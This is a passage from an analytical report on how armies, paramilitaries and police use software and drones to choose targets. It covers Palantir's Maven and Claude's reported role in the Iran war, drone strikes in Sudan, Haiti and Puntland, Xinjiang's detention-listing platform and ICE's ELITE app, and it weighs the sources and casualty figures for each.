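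The claim that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 has also been repeated outside its original context. Tech Brew applies it to Iran, but CSIS traces it to an assessment of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using the Smart System, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. The result therefore comes from exercises and applies to one kind of target. The comparison may also be uneven, because it isn't clear that both figures cover the same jobs, or that the 20 include anyone who trained the models or prepared the data.

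Software can find targets faster, but the number worth hitting, such as Iran's missile launchers, is limited. In July 2026, after two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper advised against continuing. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that he described the designated targets as mostly exhausted.

### What Claude did, and what the admiral said

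The Smart System also contains a language model, until now Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of what it did in the Iran war differ. War on the Rocks says that the system, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) relays reports that AI generated hundreds of recommended targets, and credits Claude with speeding up the analysis and simulating battlefield scenarios. Manson said in the podcast that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision.

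Her version fits best with what is known about how such models work, but it is hard to separate speeding up targeting from generating targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told her that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision software and find patterns across time. For example, the vision software might detect a group of trucks, and the language model might add a shed to the target list because the trucks return to it every night. Whether anything like this happened in Iran is not public, so Claude's role in choosing targets there is still only reported, and its extent is unknown.

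In a video on 11 March, Cooper said that AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said that people were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Nothing public contradicts either statement, but both concern the approval at the end. An officer can make the final decision on a target that software found, described, ranked and matched to a weapon, and Cooper's praise for the speed of these tools suggests that software does much of the work before that point.

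### Ukraine and Russia

Two technologies used in Ukraine are often treated as one. Battlefield data systems collect video and reports from many units and show them on a shared map, while recognition software runs on the drone itself.

Ukraine's data systems generate targets. Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and helps to "identify targets and put them on a map", according to Arab News. He did not say how many targets this produces or how many of them soldiers reject.

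Ukraine also received targets that American software had found. In the first months the models performed poorly with snow and with tanks, so the American team gathered new satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using images of the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv. Manson said in the podcast that a Ukrainian shot sometimes followed an American detection within seconds.

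These systems do more than generate targets. In Ukraine, Maven also drew on social media and received an alert whenever someone posted about a missile explosion. Manson told Hendrix that the purpose was to judge whether local opinion was shifting towards Russia, and so where Ukraine should send its limited troops and ammunition.

Whether a drone's software generates targets depends on what it does. Guidance software doesn't, because it only steers the drone to something the pilot has picked. Software that draws a box around a vehicle the pilot had missed does propose a target, but only to one pilot and only briefly. A drone that then attacked the vehicle by itself would be an autonomous weapon.

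Most drones in this war seem to be of the simpler kind. Ukraine uses around four million drones a year, by Manson's figure, and she called a drone that can fly alone, identify a target and attack it "much harder tech" than those now in use there. The United States has tested more ambitious prototypes in the region, including Whiplash, an armed jet ski tried on the Black Sea, and a rudimentary version of Goalkeeper, an aerial drone that its developers adapted to attack enemy targets. Her account of a related American project suggests why progress is slow. Its developers trained Maven algorithms to recognise Chinese warships and tried to install them on sea drones, but spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship, and the drones' manufacturers preferred their own algorithms.

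The evidence on Russia is weaker. Arab News writes that both sides use AI to process data and select targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, lists Russia among the countries whose armies have built AI into targeting tasks. Neither describes a Russian system or gives a number, so this evidence doesn't show what the software produces or how much of it Russian commanders act on.

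### NATO, China and the United Kingdom

NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in the spring of 2025, so the alliance has software that can propose targets. The claim that any NATO commander has used it to choose one is still graded "not shown", since a headquarters can also use the software's map to follow its own troops or plan an exercise.

RUSI's list also includes China and the United Kingdom, again without naming a system. Under British doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea. Even an accurate list of candidate targets helps with neither question unless it gives the reasons for including each one.

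China matters here mainly as the rival American officials have in mind. Manson devotes a chapter to the idea of an arms race between the two countries. When she asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, he replied that it is very difficult to know what is in the mind of one's enemy.

### Why it is spreading

The first reason is the amount of data. A chief technology officer at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images, and Maxar has launched more satellites since. Armed forces collect far more than that. Haaretz reported that flight hours for Israel's Hermes drones rose fivefold in the Gaza war, and each hour produces video. Cukor said that before Maven, analysts spent about 97% of their time pulling data together and 3% analysing it. An army with more images than its analysts can study will buy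 software to read them, even if nobody there wants to automate decisions.

The second reason is speed, which officers tend to say their enemies force on them. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you". According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American officials also value Maven because selecting and reselecting targets quickly stops Iranian forces from rebuilding between strikes.

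War on the Rocks raises the concern that this pace leaves too little time for review, calculating that a thousand strikes in 24 hours allows about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure holds only if one person considers every strike in turn on the day itself, but staff can work in parallel and start long before the first aircraft takes off. The calculation is more worrying for targets that appear during the fighting, because nobody could have reviewed them beforehand.

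Speed does not necessarily win wars. Manson pointed out to Hendrix in April that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in Iran, despite the huge number of targets it had struck. She cited Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, who had recently said that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. The software may have found exactly what its users asked for, but the outcome weakens the argument that an army without such software will lose.

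Palantir sells the same platform to the Pentagon and to NATO. CSIS estimates that about 80,000 people now use the American version, up from 20,000 in May 2025, but the estimate relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget, and the Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a companion system. It helped that Palantir courted mid-ranking officers near the front line before generals, and hired people from those ranks.

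Selling one product to many armies makes adoption easier, because later buyers don't have to build anything and can cite the first as a precedent. But a flaw in the product can then affect several armies at once. RUSI expects some European governments to look for European suppliers instead, partly because they distrust the current American administration and because companies can now advertise that they are not American. That would divide sales among more companies without reducing the total.

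A supplier that objects can slow the spread of this software, but none has stopped it so far. After Google left in 2019, the team kept using Google's algorithms, which another contractor maintained until Apple bought that contractor and ended the work. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, and Palantir says its software can run on any company's model.

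## How do paramilitary forces and contractors choose drone targets?

Paramilitary forces, contractors and covert services are attacking people with drones in Sudan, Haiti and northern Somalia. Published accounts of the three campaigns describe attackers finding targets through informers, radio receivers, shared intelligence and pilots with cameras. None describes software proposing a target, so automated target selection is graded "not shown" in all three places.

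### Sudan: who flies and who supplies

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which have been fighting the Sudanese army since April 2023, grew out of the Janjaweed, militias notorious for mass killing in Darfur two decades ago. The RSF flew short-range drones over Khartoum in the first month of the war. Long-range drones followed soon after the army retook the capital in March 2025, according to a writer from Khartoum in War on the Rocks. By May, the RSF could attack Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from their strongholds.

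Foreigners fly some of these drones. A UN fact-finding mission estimated that the RSF's backers recruited between 350 and 2,000 Colombian contractors to operate drones and train fighters, according to a human rights group's summary on the news site allAfrica. The estimate combines pilots and trainers, so the number who flew drones could be small. Some of the contractors took part in the assault on El Fasher, the last major city in Darfur that the RSF had not yet captured. The UN Security Council sanctioned two people linked to the recruitment in April 2026, and the US Treasury has sanctioned Colombians who piloted drones. Colombia acknowledged its nationals' involvement, and the mission found no evidence that the Colombian state was responsible.

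The War on the Rocks article also cites a New York Times report that personnel from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directed Chinese-made drones from bases in Chad. If so, someone in Chad working for the UAE may have picked targets in Sudan.

The RSF's long-range drones are mostly Chinese. In April 2025, Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which tracks the war through satellite images and other open sources, reported six of them at Nyala airport in South Darfur, either CH-95s or FH-95s. Amnesty International found that the RSF also had the Wing Loong II, and that the UAE had provided both this model and the FH-95. For short distances, the RSF uses quadcopters from commercial markets, including China and Serbia. It modifies them to drop mortar rounds or explode on impact, according to the Sudanese news outlet Ayin.

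The UN mission traced weapons, drones and fighters along routes through the UAE, Chad, south-eastern Libya and Puntland, with Nyala airport as a main entry point. The UAE called the allegations a "false media campaign", but the mission concluded that individuals and entities linked to the UAE played a significant role in the network. Amnesty goes further, claiming that the UAE itself supplied the drones.

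### El Fasher and El Obeid

The most detailed account of how RSF drones found people comes from Nathaniel Raymond, who runs the Yale lab. He described the attack on El Fasher in an interview that the American television station KATC published. Drones took off from Nyala, flew about 150 miles north and circled over the city without attacking. They collected communications data to locate people in hiding, stopped residents from calling for help and prevented videos from getting out. Then the RSF launched quadcopters with cameras and explosives from the earth wall it had built to keep people from escaping. The quadcopters attacked people in bomb shelters, mosques, community kitchens and schools. A drone strike on the al-Safiya mosque killed 78 people.

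Khaled's *Drones are Making Sudan's War Even Deadlier for Civilians* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Raymond calling the use of these drones a "layered, hunter-killer concept of operations". He said the drones targeted civilians wherever they detected a signal.

To find a phone this way, a receiver measures the direction of its signal from two points on the drone's flight path, and the two bearings cross at the phone. Someone watching a screen can then send a quadcopter there, without software that identifies who is holding the phone. A program could instead send the quadcopter by treating every signal as a target, but nothing Raymond described requires one. He didn't explain in either interview how the lab determined what the drones were collecting. Satellite images can show drones parked at Nyala, but not what their receivers picked up.

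If Raymond is right, using a phone was enough to make someone a target at El Fasher, a much cruder method than SKYNET, which compared 80 features of each phone's use. Raymond thinks the aim was to stop trapped people from calling for help, not to find fighters. The method would be terrible at finding fighters, because most people sending signals from a besieged city are civilians.

In May 2026, Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, blamed both sides in the country's war for nine drone attacks on civilian vehicles that killed at least 36 people in ten days. The group said the attacks may not have been indiscriminate, because some drones use visual monitoring technology that can distinguish targets. This could mean recognition software, or just a camera good enough for a pilot to tell a bus from an army truck. In either case, an operator who could see that a vehicle was civilian and attacked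 it anyway did so deliberately.

The RSF did not need to search for many of its later targets. Amnesty investigated nine strikes in and around El Obeid, an army-held city in North Kordofan, between June and August 2026. The strikes killed 37 civilians and injured 10. Four hit infrastructure such as the power station and fuel stations, which anyone can find on a map. Three hit residential areas and two hit moving vehicles. Amnesty did not identify a military objective near any of the sites and said the strikes should be investigated as war crimes.

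The strikes on groups of people are harder to explain. On 10 June a drone killed at least five people who were taking a body to Dalil cemetery, including the father and brother of a man who had died in another drone strike that morning. A survivor saw the drone circling above their vehicle seconds before it fired, so the operator may well have been watching them. On 6 July another drone hit a vehicle full of wedding guests and killed 13. From the air, a funeral party can look like a group of fighters on the move, a problem also seen in the CIA's signature strikes. The public evidence doesn't show whether the operators made this mistake or knew what they were looking at.

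Amnesty's count of 37 deaths covers only the nine strikes it examined. Its cases from 10 and 11 June include at least 15 deaths, whereas Emergency Lawyers counted 23 in an attack that began on the evening of 10 June and continued the next day, according to AFP's *Drone strikes on key Sudan city kill 23* (2026). The strikes have continued since. War on the Rocks reports that RSF drones hit a shelter for displaced people in El Obeid in October, killing at least 13 children.

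In its reply to Amnesty on 24 October, the RSF denied responsibility for the civilian casualties and blamed the army, without offering evidence. It also said it was considering a "Specialized Investigative Committee" and would try to comply better with "legal procedures governing the verification of military objectives". The wording implies that the RSF has some way of checking targets, but in the passages Amnesty quotes, the RSF doesn't explain who does the checking or what they look at.

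The Sudanese army also carries out such strikes, using Turkish and Iranian drones among others. The UN mission attributed to the army an attack on the teaching hospital in Ad-Da'ein, East Darfur, that killed at least 70 people. The army denied targeting the hospital, and two military officials told the Associated Press that the intended target was a nearby police station. The Yale researchers found the police station untouched. If the officials were telling the truth, the error came after the army chose its target. Emergency Lawyers reported that an army drone killed 35 people at a court session in August 2026.

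According to UN figures, which cover both sides, drones killed at least 880 civilians in Sudan between January and April 2026, more than 80% of civilian deaths in the conflict. By the end of June the total had passed 1,100.

### Haiti: the prime minister's task force

In Haiti, the government's side operates the drones. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up a task force in 2025 to fight the gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. It works outside the normal oversight of the national police and includes private contractors, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. One contractor is Vectus Global, the company of Erik Prince, who also founded the security contractor Blackwater. Vectus sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract.

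It isn't entirely clear who flies the drones. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), an Italian report from Port-au-Prince, says that foreign contractors fly them using video headsets and work alongside some Haitian police. The UN's office in Haiti more cautiously attributes the attacks to the task force, which it says operates with support from Vectus. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

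The American ambassador confirmed that the State Department had licensed Vectus to export defence services to Haiti, according to a Human Rights Watch statement reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026).

Human Rights Watch counted 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The operations killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738, and the deadliest strike killed 57. Attacks roughly doubled, from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January.

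The total is nearly nine deaths per operation. Il Post interprets this as about eight deaths per drone, compared with usually one in Ukraine, and suggests that Haiti's crowded neighbourhoods may explain the difference. But an operation can involve several drones, so the number of deaths per drone is probably lower.

### How the Haitian dead were classified

Of the 1,243 dead, Human Rights Watch lists 43 adults who were reportedly not members of criminal groups, and 17 children. Nobody has shown that the remaining 1,183 people, 95% of the total, were all gang members. The figures come from attacks that organisations working in Haiti reported, according to a map caption by Human Rights Watch (2026). They don't show how those organisations established who each dead person was.

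The UN human rights office recorded 60 people with no gang affiliation killed and 49 injured in drone and helicopter operations up to 15 January 2026. Human Rights Watch reports the same two totals, but it lists 17 children among the dead, while the UN lists 13. The matching totals suggest that the two organizations used some of the same records, so their counts may not be independent.

The UN office says that the 60 were struck near the targeted locations, so they were bystanders. Someone whom the pilot followed and attacked by mistake would be hard to recognise as a civilian afterwards, because people might assume from the attack that he was a gang member and count him in the 95%.

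The figures for other operations give some reason to suspect this. According to the UN office, 16% of casualties across all security force operations in the period it reviewed were people not involved in the violence. For drone operations, the share is about 5.5%, based on Human Rights Watch's figures. Drones may be more precise than police officers firing in a crowded street. But observers may also find it harder to identify the dead after an explosion in territory that a gang controls.

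A person's sex may also affect whether they are labeled a gang member. Among injured adults with no gang affiliation, the UN office counted 30 women and nine men, which could mean that people more readily take a wounded man for a gang member. But the pattern doesn't hold among the dead, where the office counted 28 men and 19 women.

Accounts of even the best-known strike differ. In September 2025, drones hit a party that gang members were attending in Simon Pelé, part of the Cité Soleil slum. The UN office mentions four children killed while playing in a nearby street. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, counts 15 dead civilians, eight of them children. If the count of 15 is right, this attack caused a quarter of the 60 deaths that the UN recorded in more than ten months.

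Figures also change as people repeat them. The UN's office in Haiti reported that drone strikes in the first quarter of 2026 claimed 69 victims from the general population, including five children. Small Wars Journal quotes this correctly, then states in its own analysis that one attack on a gang leader's home killed all 69.

### How the task force finds people

The task force has not explained how it picks targets. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* notes that the international community has received no information on the task force's mandate or composition.

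Few accounts explain how the police found a particular man. One, in Haïti Liberté's *As Foreign Troops and Mercenaries Step Up Violence in Haiti, Disinformation Surges* (2026), concerns Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in Cité Soleil and died on 5 November 2026. It relies on a single unnamed witness, and the newspaper is openly hostile to the foreign intervention. According to the witness, the police had been tracking Saintil for several days when an informer told them he was in Drouillard, far from his base. They ambushed his car as he left and shot him several times. He got out, and his men carried him away on a door. Some of them fired into the air, and officers in an armoured car, thinking they were under fire, sent a drone that set Saintil's car alight. Saintil died on an operating table.

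The Miami Herald, relying largely on the police and a Haitian human rights group, reported that a drone strike killed Saintil. The witness gave a different cause of death but more detail about the targeting. In the witness's account, an informer and days of surveillance located Saintil, and a misunderstanding during a gunfight then made his car a drone target. If this is accurate, no list of suspects, automated or otherwise, would explain the decision to target the car.

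The Global Initiative found in March 2026 that the drones had forced gang leaders to move constantly and made it harder for them to attack during the day, but that no major leader had been killed or arrested. Some leaders dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians, so a pilot may correctly identify a leader and follow him all day without ever finding him alone.

The government presents the campaign as a success. After Saintil's death, the prime minister wrote, "One less gang leader," according to Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026). Most public information about Vectus's role comes from the American ambassador, the UN and the police, not the company.

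On 19 November the police raided Martissant, a district on the main road south, with a task force that included Vectus staff. The police said they had killed at least 34 suspected gang members and that no civilians were hurt. Local media reported explosive drones. Inquisitr's *Haiti police say Martissant raid killed at least 34 suspected gang members* (2026) reports that it was not immediately clear who had died and that nobody had independently confirmed the toll.

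Il Post reported in December that the campaign had slowed because gangs had left some of the central neighbourhoods that the drones hit most often. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for years told the paper that drones had helped the police take a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. He doubted that the security forces had enough people to hold the areas they had retaken.

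Troops from El Salvador who arrived in late October brought their own explosive drones, one of which accidentally killed three Salvadoran soldiers who were handling it. The UN-authorised Gang Suppression Force says it uses drones only for reconnaissance. In its study, Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs were making significant use of drones.

### Puntland: strikes that nobody claims

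Puntland, a largely self-governing region of northern Somalia, is at war with the local branch of Islamic State and with al-Shabaab, a group linked to al-Qaeda. Puntland's authorities have no aircraft or drones of their own, according to Somali Guardian's *Four civilians killed in northeastern Somalia airstrike as civilian toll rises*. Foreign partners carry out the airstrikes, and often none of them claims responsibility.

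A Guardian investigation published in November 2026 linked many of these strikes to the UAE. According to Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026), Puntland security officials told the paper that Emirati drones had been attacking the area with American support for almost two years, and more often in the past 12 months. The drones fly from an Emirati base at Bosaso airport. The United States has an intelligence centre at the same site, staffed by the CIA and US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on the continent, according to Axadle's *Civilians reportedly killed in covert UAE and US airstrikes in Somalia*.

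The investigation centres on a strike on 10 November near Togga Gaaca, about 35 kilometres from Bosaso. The strike killed two men in their twenties, Abdirahman Gabayre Dirir and Awil Anjel Mohamed, and caused one other civilian casualty. A relative said the two men had been gathering frankincense. Weapons experts who examined photographs of fragments found near the bodies said a tail fin most likely came from a Chinese GB-25 or GB-50 guided bomb.

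The UAE has reportedly bought GB-50s, but drones that can carry such bombs are becoming common in Africa, so the fin alone doesn't prove who dropped the bomb. The rest of the case against the UAE is by elimination. Puntland officials said that only the United States and the UAE carry out air strikes in those mountains, and Africa Command said that it "did not conduct a strike" that day. The UAE did not answer the Guardian's questions.

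Puntland officials said the UAE and the United States share information on targets. Twenty-two members of the Puntland Maritime Police Force, a unit the UAE helped create in the early 2010s, work in shifts at the Emirati and American bases and help coordinate strikes. US Africa Command would not give details and confirmed only that it "coordinates with other countries conducting military operations" (WardheerNews, *US-backed UAE 'ghost strikes' killing civilians in Somalia*, 2026).

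Nobody has said what the shared information consists of. It could be a pair of coordinates, a name, a video feed or a file that analysts have worked on for weeks. American forces in the Middle East are known to use target-finding software, so a target passed to an Emirati pilot could in principle have come from such software. No public evidence suggests that this happened in Puntland. If it did, the maritime police might not know, and nobody could tell from a piece of tail fin.

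One account indicates what an operator saw before an attack. DeCamp's *US and UAE Launch Airstrikes Against al-Shabaab in Northern Somalia* (2026) relays an AFP report that an Emirati drone attacked four al-Shabaab militants on 20 October while they were planting roadside bombs. The attack wounded two, and Puntland troops then moved in and killed two fighters. A camera and a person watching the video would be enough to find such a target.

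AFP called the strike the first known Emirati strike in Somalia in nearly a year, but the Guardian's sources said such strikes had increased over the same period. The reports could both be right if most of the strikes never became public. However, the Guardian's sources are anonymous officials, and nobody has published a count that would confirm the increase.

Local people have also mistaken a US strike for an Emirati one. In September 2025 a drone killed Omar Abdullahi, a clan elder, in his car in the neighbouring Sanaag region. *US Takes Credit for Somalia Airstrike* reports that local people blamed the UAE until Africa Command said that it had carried out the strike and that Abdullahi was an arms dealer for al-Shabaab. In Drop Site News' *We never feared drones until they killed Omar*, residents and Somali officials dispute that he was an arms dealer. A commander of a regional paramilitary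 unit who had known him since the 1970s said that he had helped lead the fight against Islamist groups. Africa Command withheld details of the operation, so the public cannot check how it concluded that he was an arms dealer.

Bosaso also connects this campaign to the war in Sudan. Human Rights Watch reported in May 2026 that the UAE was using the base to send equipment and personnel to support the RSF, according to allAfrica's *Somalie*. Somalia's federal government cancelled its agreements with the UAE earlier in the year and ordered the Emirati ambassador to leave in November, but Puntland's government controls Bosaso.

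### Why sensors have spread further than target lists

The RSF can fly a drone over a city 150 miles away and search for phone signals. A task force with about 200 contractors can follow a gang leader's car through a slum, and an Emirati drone can watch four men dig a hole in a mountain road. Each force can now find people from a distance, but none of the evidence shows that software decides whom to look for.

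One likely reason is that these forces don't need target-finding software yet. The RSF could find El Obeid's power station without it. Haiti's task force carried out about three operations a week during the period Human Rights Watch studied, a pace that a few informers and pilots can sustain. Israel and the United States adopted the software because they had more images than analysts could study and wanted hundreds of targets a day.

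Secrecy is the other possible explanation, and it is strongest in Puntland, where the UAE doesn't acknowledge the recent strikes. In Haiti and Sudan, outsiders do have some testimony about how the drones found people. A contractor's statement or a captured control station could change the grade in any of the three cases.

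## Do police and border forces use software to list people for arrest?

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, and immigration officers in the United States have used software that lists people for them to act on. Here a "target" is a person to question, detain or deport, not someone to kill. The software turns data into a list in much the same way as military software does.

Arrest lists differ from military target lists in the harm they can do and the law that applies. Officers can release someone they detained by mistake, although release doesn't undo a year in a camp, and a deported person may never get back. In war, membership of an enemy force can make a person a lawful target, but police generally need grounds to suspect an individual. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are limited to war, so they don't cover arrest lists.

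### What triggered a flag in Xinjiang

From late 2016 the Chinese government detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, with up to one million people in camps by some estimates. Police drew up lists of suspects with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which a state-owned military contractor supplied. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform. The group had obtained a copy of the app, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

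The platform drew on checkpoints, cameras with facial recognition, receivers that log nearby phones, electricity records and parcel deliveries. From July 2016, for example, petrol stations began making drivers swipe an ID card before filling up, while a camera read the number plate. If the driver wasn't the car's registered owner, the platform flagged the mismatch for an officer to investigate. The officer chose a reason from a menu, such as a borrowed or rented car, and noted whether the case needed further investigation.

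The app listed 36 types of person for special attention. Some had a plausible connection to security, such as relatives of people who had blown themselves up. But the list also included households that used an "abnormal" amount of electricity, people who seldom used their front door, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", and people who had given up their smartphones. Officers had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp and Telegram. A relative's new phone number could be enough to prompt an investigation. Much of this behaviour was not a crime under Chinese law.

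It isn't clear how sophisticated the software was. Human Rights Watch thought that much of it ran on simple conditions, such as investigating a driver who doesn't own the vehicle. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, called it a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgement with artificial intelligence, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Human Rights Watch had better evidence because it examined code, but that code came from the app, not the central system. A rule about front doors resembles the CIA's "signatures" more than SKYNET's statistical model, because an official must have decided beforehand that the behaviour was suspicious.

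### One week in June 2017

In 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, leaked documents that included four internal bulletins about the platform. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers 19 to 25 June 2017, when the platform gave local officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The bulletin also breaks down what the officials did with these people.

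| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Unaccounted for | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant the camps. The official manual set a minimum stay of one year, although some former detainees say they got out sooner. Officials therefore detained about two-thirds of the people flagged, and only about 4% of those detainees went into criminal detention. In Kashgar, the prefecture with the most names, officials sent 11,165 people to the camps and reported no criminal detentions.

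The two-thirds detention rate measures how readily officials detained people, not how often the software was right. ICIJ found that the documents instructed officials to make arrests in almost any circumstance unless they could "rule out" their suspicions.

Officials also reported that some names were hard to check because people had moved away, phones were registered to somebody else, or the person was dead and others were using the documents. These are all reasons to doubt a flag, but the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered staff to pursue them. Another bulletin, *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), listed at least 4,122 people as leads because they had opened and closed an account at least three times on the same ID card.

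China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It denied that there were detention camps in Xinjiang, described the sites as vocational centres for preventing terrorism, and said the region had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Mulvenon, who reviewed the documents for ICIJ, said they matched every classified template he had seen. The app's code is separate evidence of the same practice, because it also shows that the platform sends officers names to investigate. Even if the region had gone three years without an attack, that wouldn't show that the people flagged had been planning one.

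The platform's past use to choose people for detention is documented, but the bulletins date from June 2017 and the version of the app from November 2017. Neither can show whether police still use the platform in 2026 or, if they do, what would trigger a flag.

### ELITE, the American tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds, detains and deports people whom the US government considers to be in the country unlawfully. Some critics call it paramilitary, citing its armed raids, while others object that it is a civilian law enforcement agency.

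In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed that ICE was using an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) from Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System. The app puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE used it to look for places where many people it might detain could be living. 404 Media later published a version of the app's manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

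The data come from government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet, according to *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026). The most contested source is the Department of Health and Human Services, whose records include addresses from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An up-to-date address that a patient gives to a clinic may therefore reach ICE.

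The score rates the address, unlike the scores that armies' software gives people for suspected membership. It doesn't measure whether someone is deportable or dangerous. If a certain score meant a 70% chance that an address was current, officers who visited ten such addresses could expect about three to be out of date, and would meet whoever lived there now. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that relying on such scores raises questions about probable cause, the factual grounds that American officers need for an arrest.

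The app spread quickly. ICE added more than 12,000 employees in a hiring surge, and *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said ELITE comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said new recruits could open it before their background checks were complete. The government never published the app's legally required privacy assessment. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, responded to Loftus.

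### An address book or a target list?

DHS has described ELITE as a tool that produces "normalized address data", meaning addresses from different databases put into one format. DHS doesn't consider this output a principal basis for legally significant decisions, so it doesn't classify ELITE as a "high impact" AI system. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues explain that this classification probably exempts ELITE from the risk management that a White House memorandum requires for high-impact systems.

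Palantir similarly told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that ICE uses ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", to find likely addresses for specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. The company calls its role "data integration". It says that the Privacy Act and agreements between agencies govern the data sharing, and that audit logs track how officers use its tools. It also denies having built a "master" database for ICE.

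Sworn testimony in Oregon contradicts the narrower account of how ICE uses ELITE. Agents there used it to decide where to carry out deportation sweeps, drawing on information "pulled from all kinds of sources". They looked for "target rich" areas, where they believed many people had some connection to immigration. The user guide's instructions for "special operations" are to switch off the filters so that the map displays every target in the dataset.

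Both descriptions could be true of different operations. An officer might use the map with its filters on to look up one man with a deportation order, while a team can turn the filters off and use it to choose a street. The testimony and the guide don't show how often officers use it each way. EFF notes that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of a Latino person with neither a criminal record nor a removal order. That fits poorly with "prioritized enforcement", but officers could have made those arrests without looking at a map, so the figure isn't evidence about ELITE.

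DHS's description is too narrow. A collection of addresses becomes a target list once officers can sort it by who might be deportable. If officers use the map to choose a neighbourhood, ELITE has affected everyone they stop there, even if they find separate grounds for each arrest. ICE's own guide and an official's testimony show that the agency uses software to list people, but ELITE's part in any particular arrest is mostly undocumented.

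It's also unclear how ELITE relates to Palantir's other work for ICE. Fortune (2026) reported a $30 million contract through 2027 for ImmigrationOS, a platform to track immigrants' movements. One of its advertised functions is "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization", which sounds a lot like ELITE, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish how the two relate under the contract.

### Finding out about a listing

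In Xinjiang, people usually learned they were listed when a machine sounded an alarm. Alim, a former detainee whose name Human Rights Watch changed, moved around freely for a week after his release. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre, and police took him to the station. They advised him to avoid public places and told him, "They update the list every day." Another man said that his family's ID cards had set off checkpoint machines ever since his detention. People had no formal way to see what the platform held about them.

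A US federal law on computer matching requires agencies that compare their records on people to sign a formal agreement, notify those people, and let them verify the information before taking any "adverse action". Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of an agreement and no clear sign that ICE had notified anyone on ELITE's map. But they aren't sure that ELITE legally counts as a "matching program", and if it doesn't, those duties might not apply.

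Just Futures Law, a group of immigrant rights lawyers, has sued for contracts, training material and messages between ICE and Palantir, as 404 Media reported. American Oversight (2026) has sued for records on the Trump administration's use of Palantir's tools. Even if both win, they are more likely to learn how the system works than which people appear on its map.

### Contesting it

If Xinjiang's authorities found nothing against a flagged public official, that person could clear their name by settling the matter with their work unit and writing a guarantee. The same instructions gave ordinary residents no such procedure. Ehmet, another former detainee, asked his village police for permission to travel because he had children, and they refused. He eventually left the region, but he had no right of appeal, and detainees had no right to a lawyer.

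In the United States, someone detained by ICE can challenge the detention in court. Challenging the listing is harder, because the detainee would first have to find out that ELITE played a part, and the government has not disclosed the app's role in stops and arrests. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know that an address came from a Medicaid file can't argue that ICE had no right to it.

### Getting a remedy

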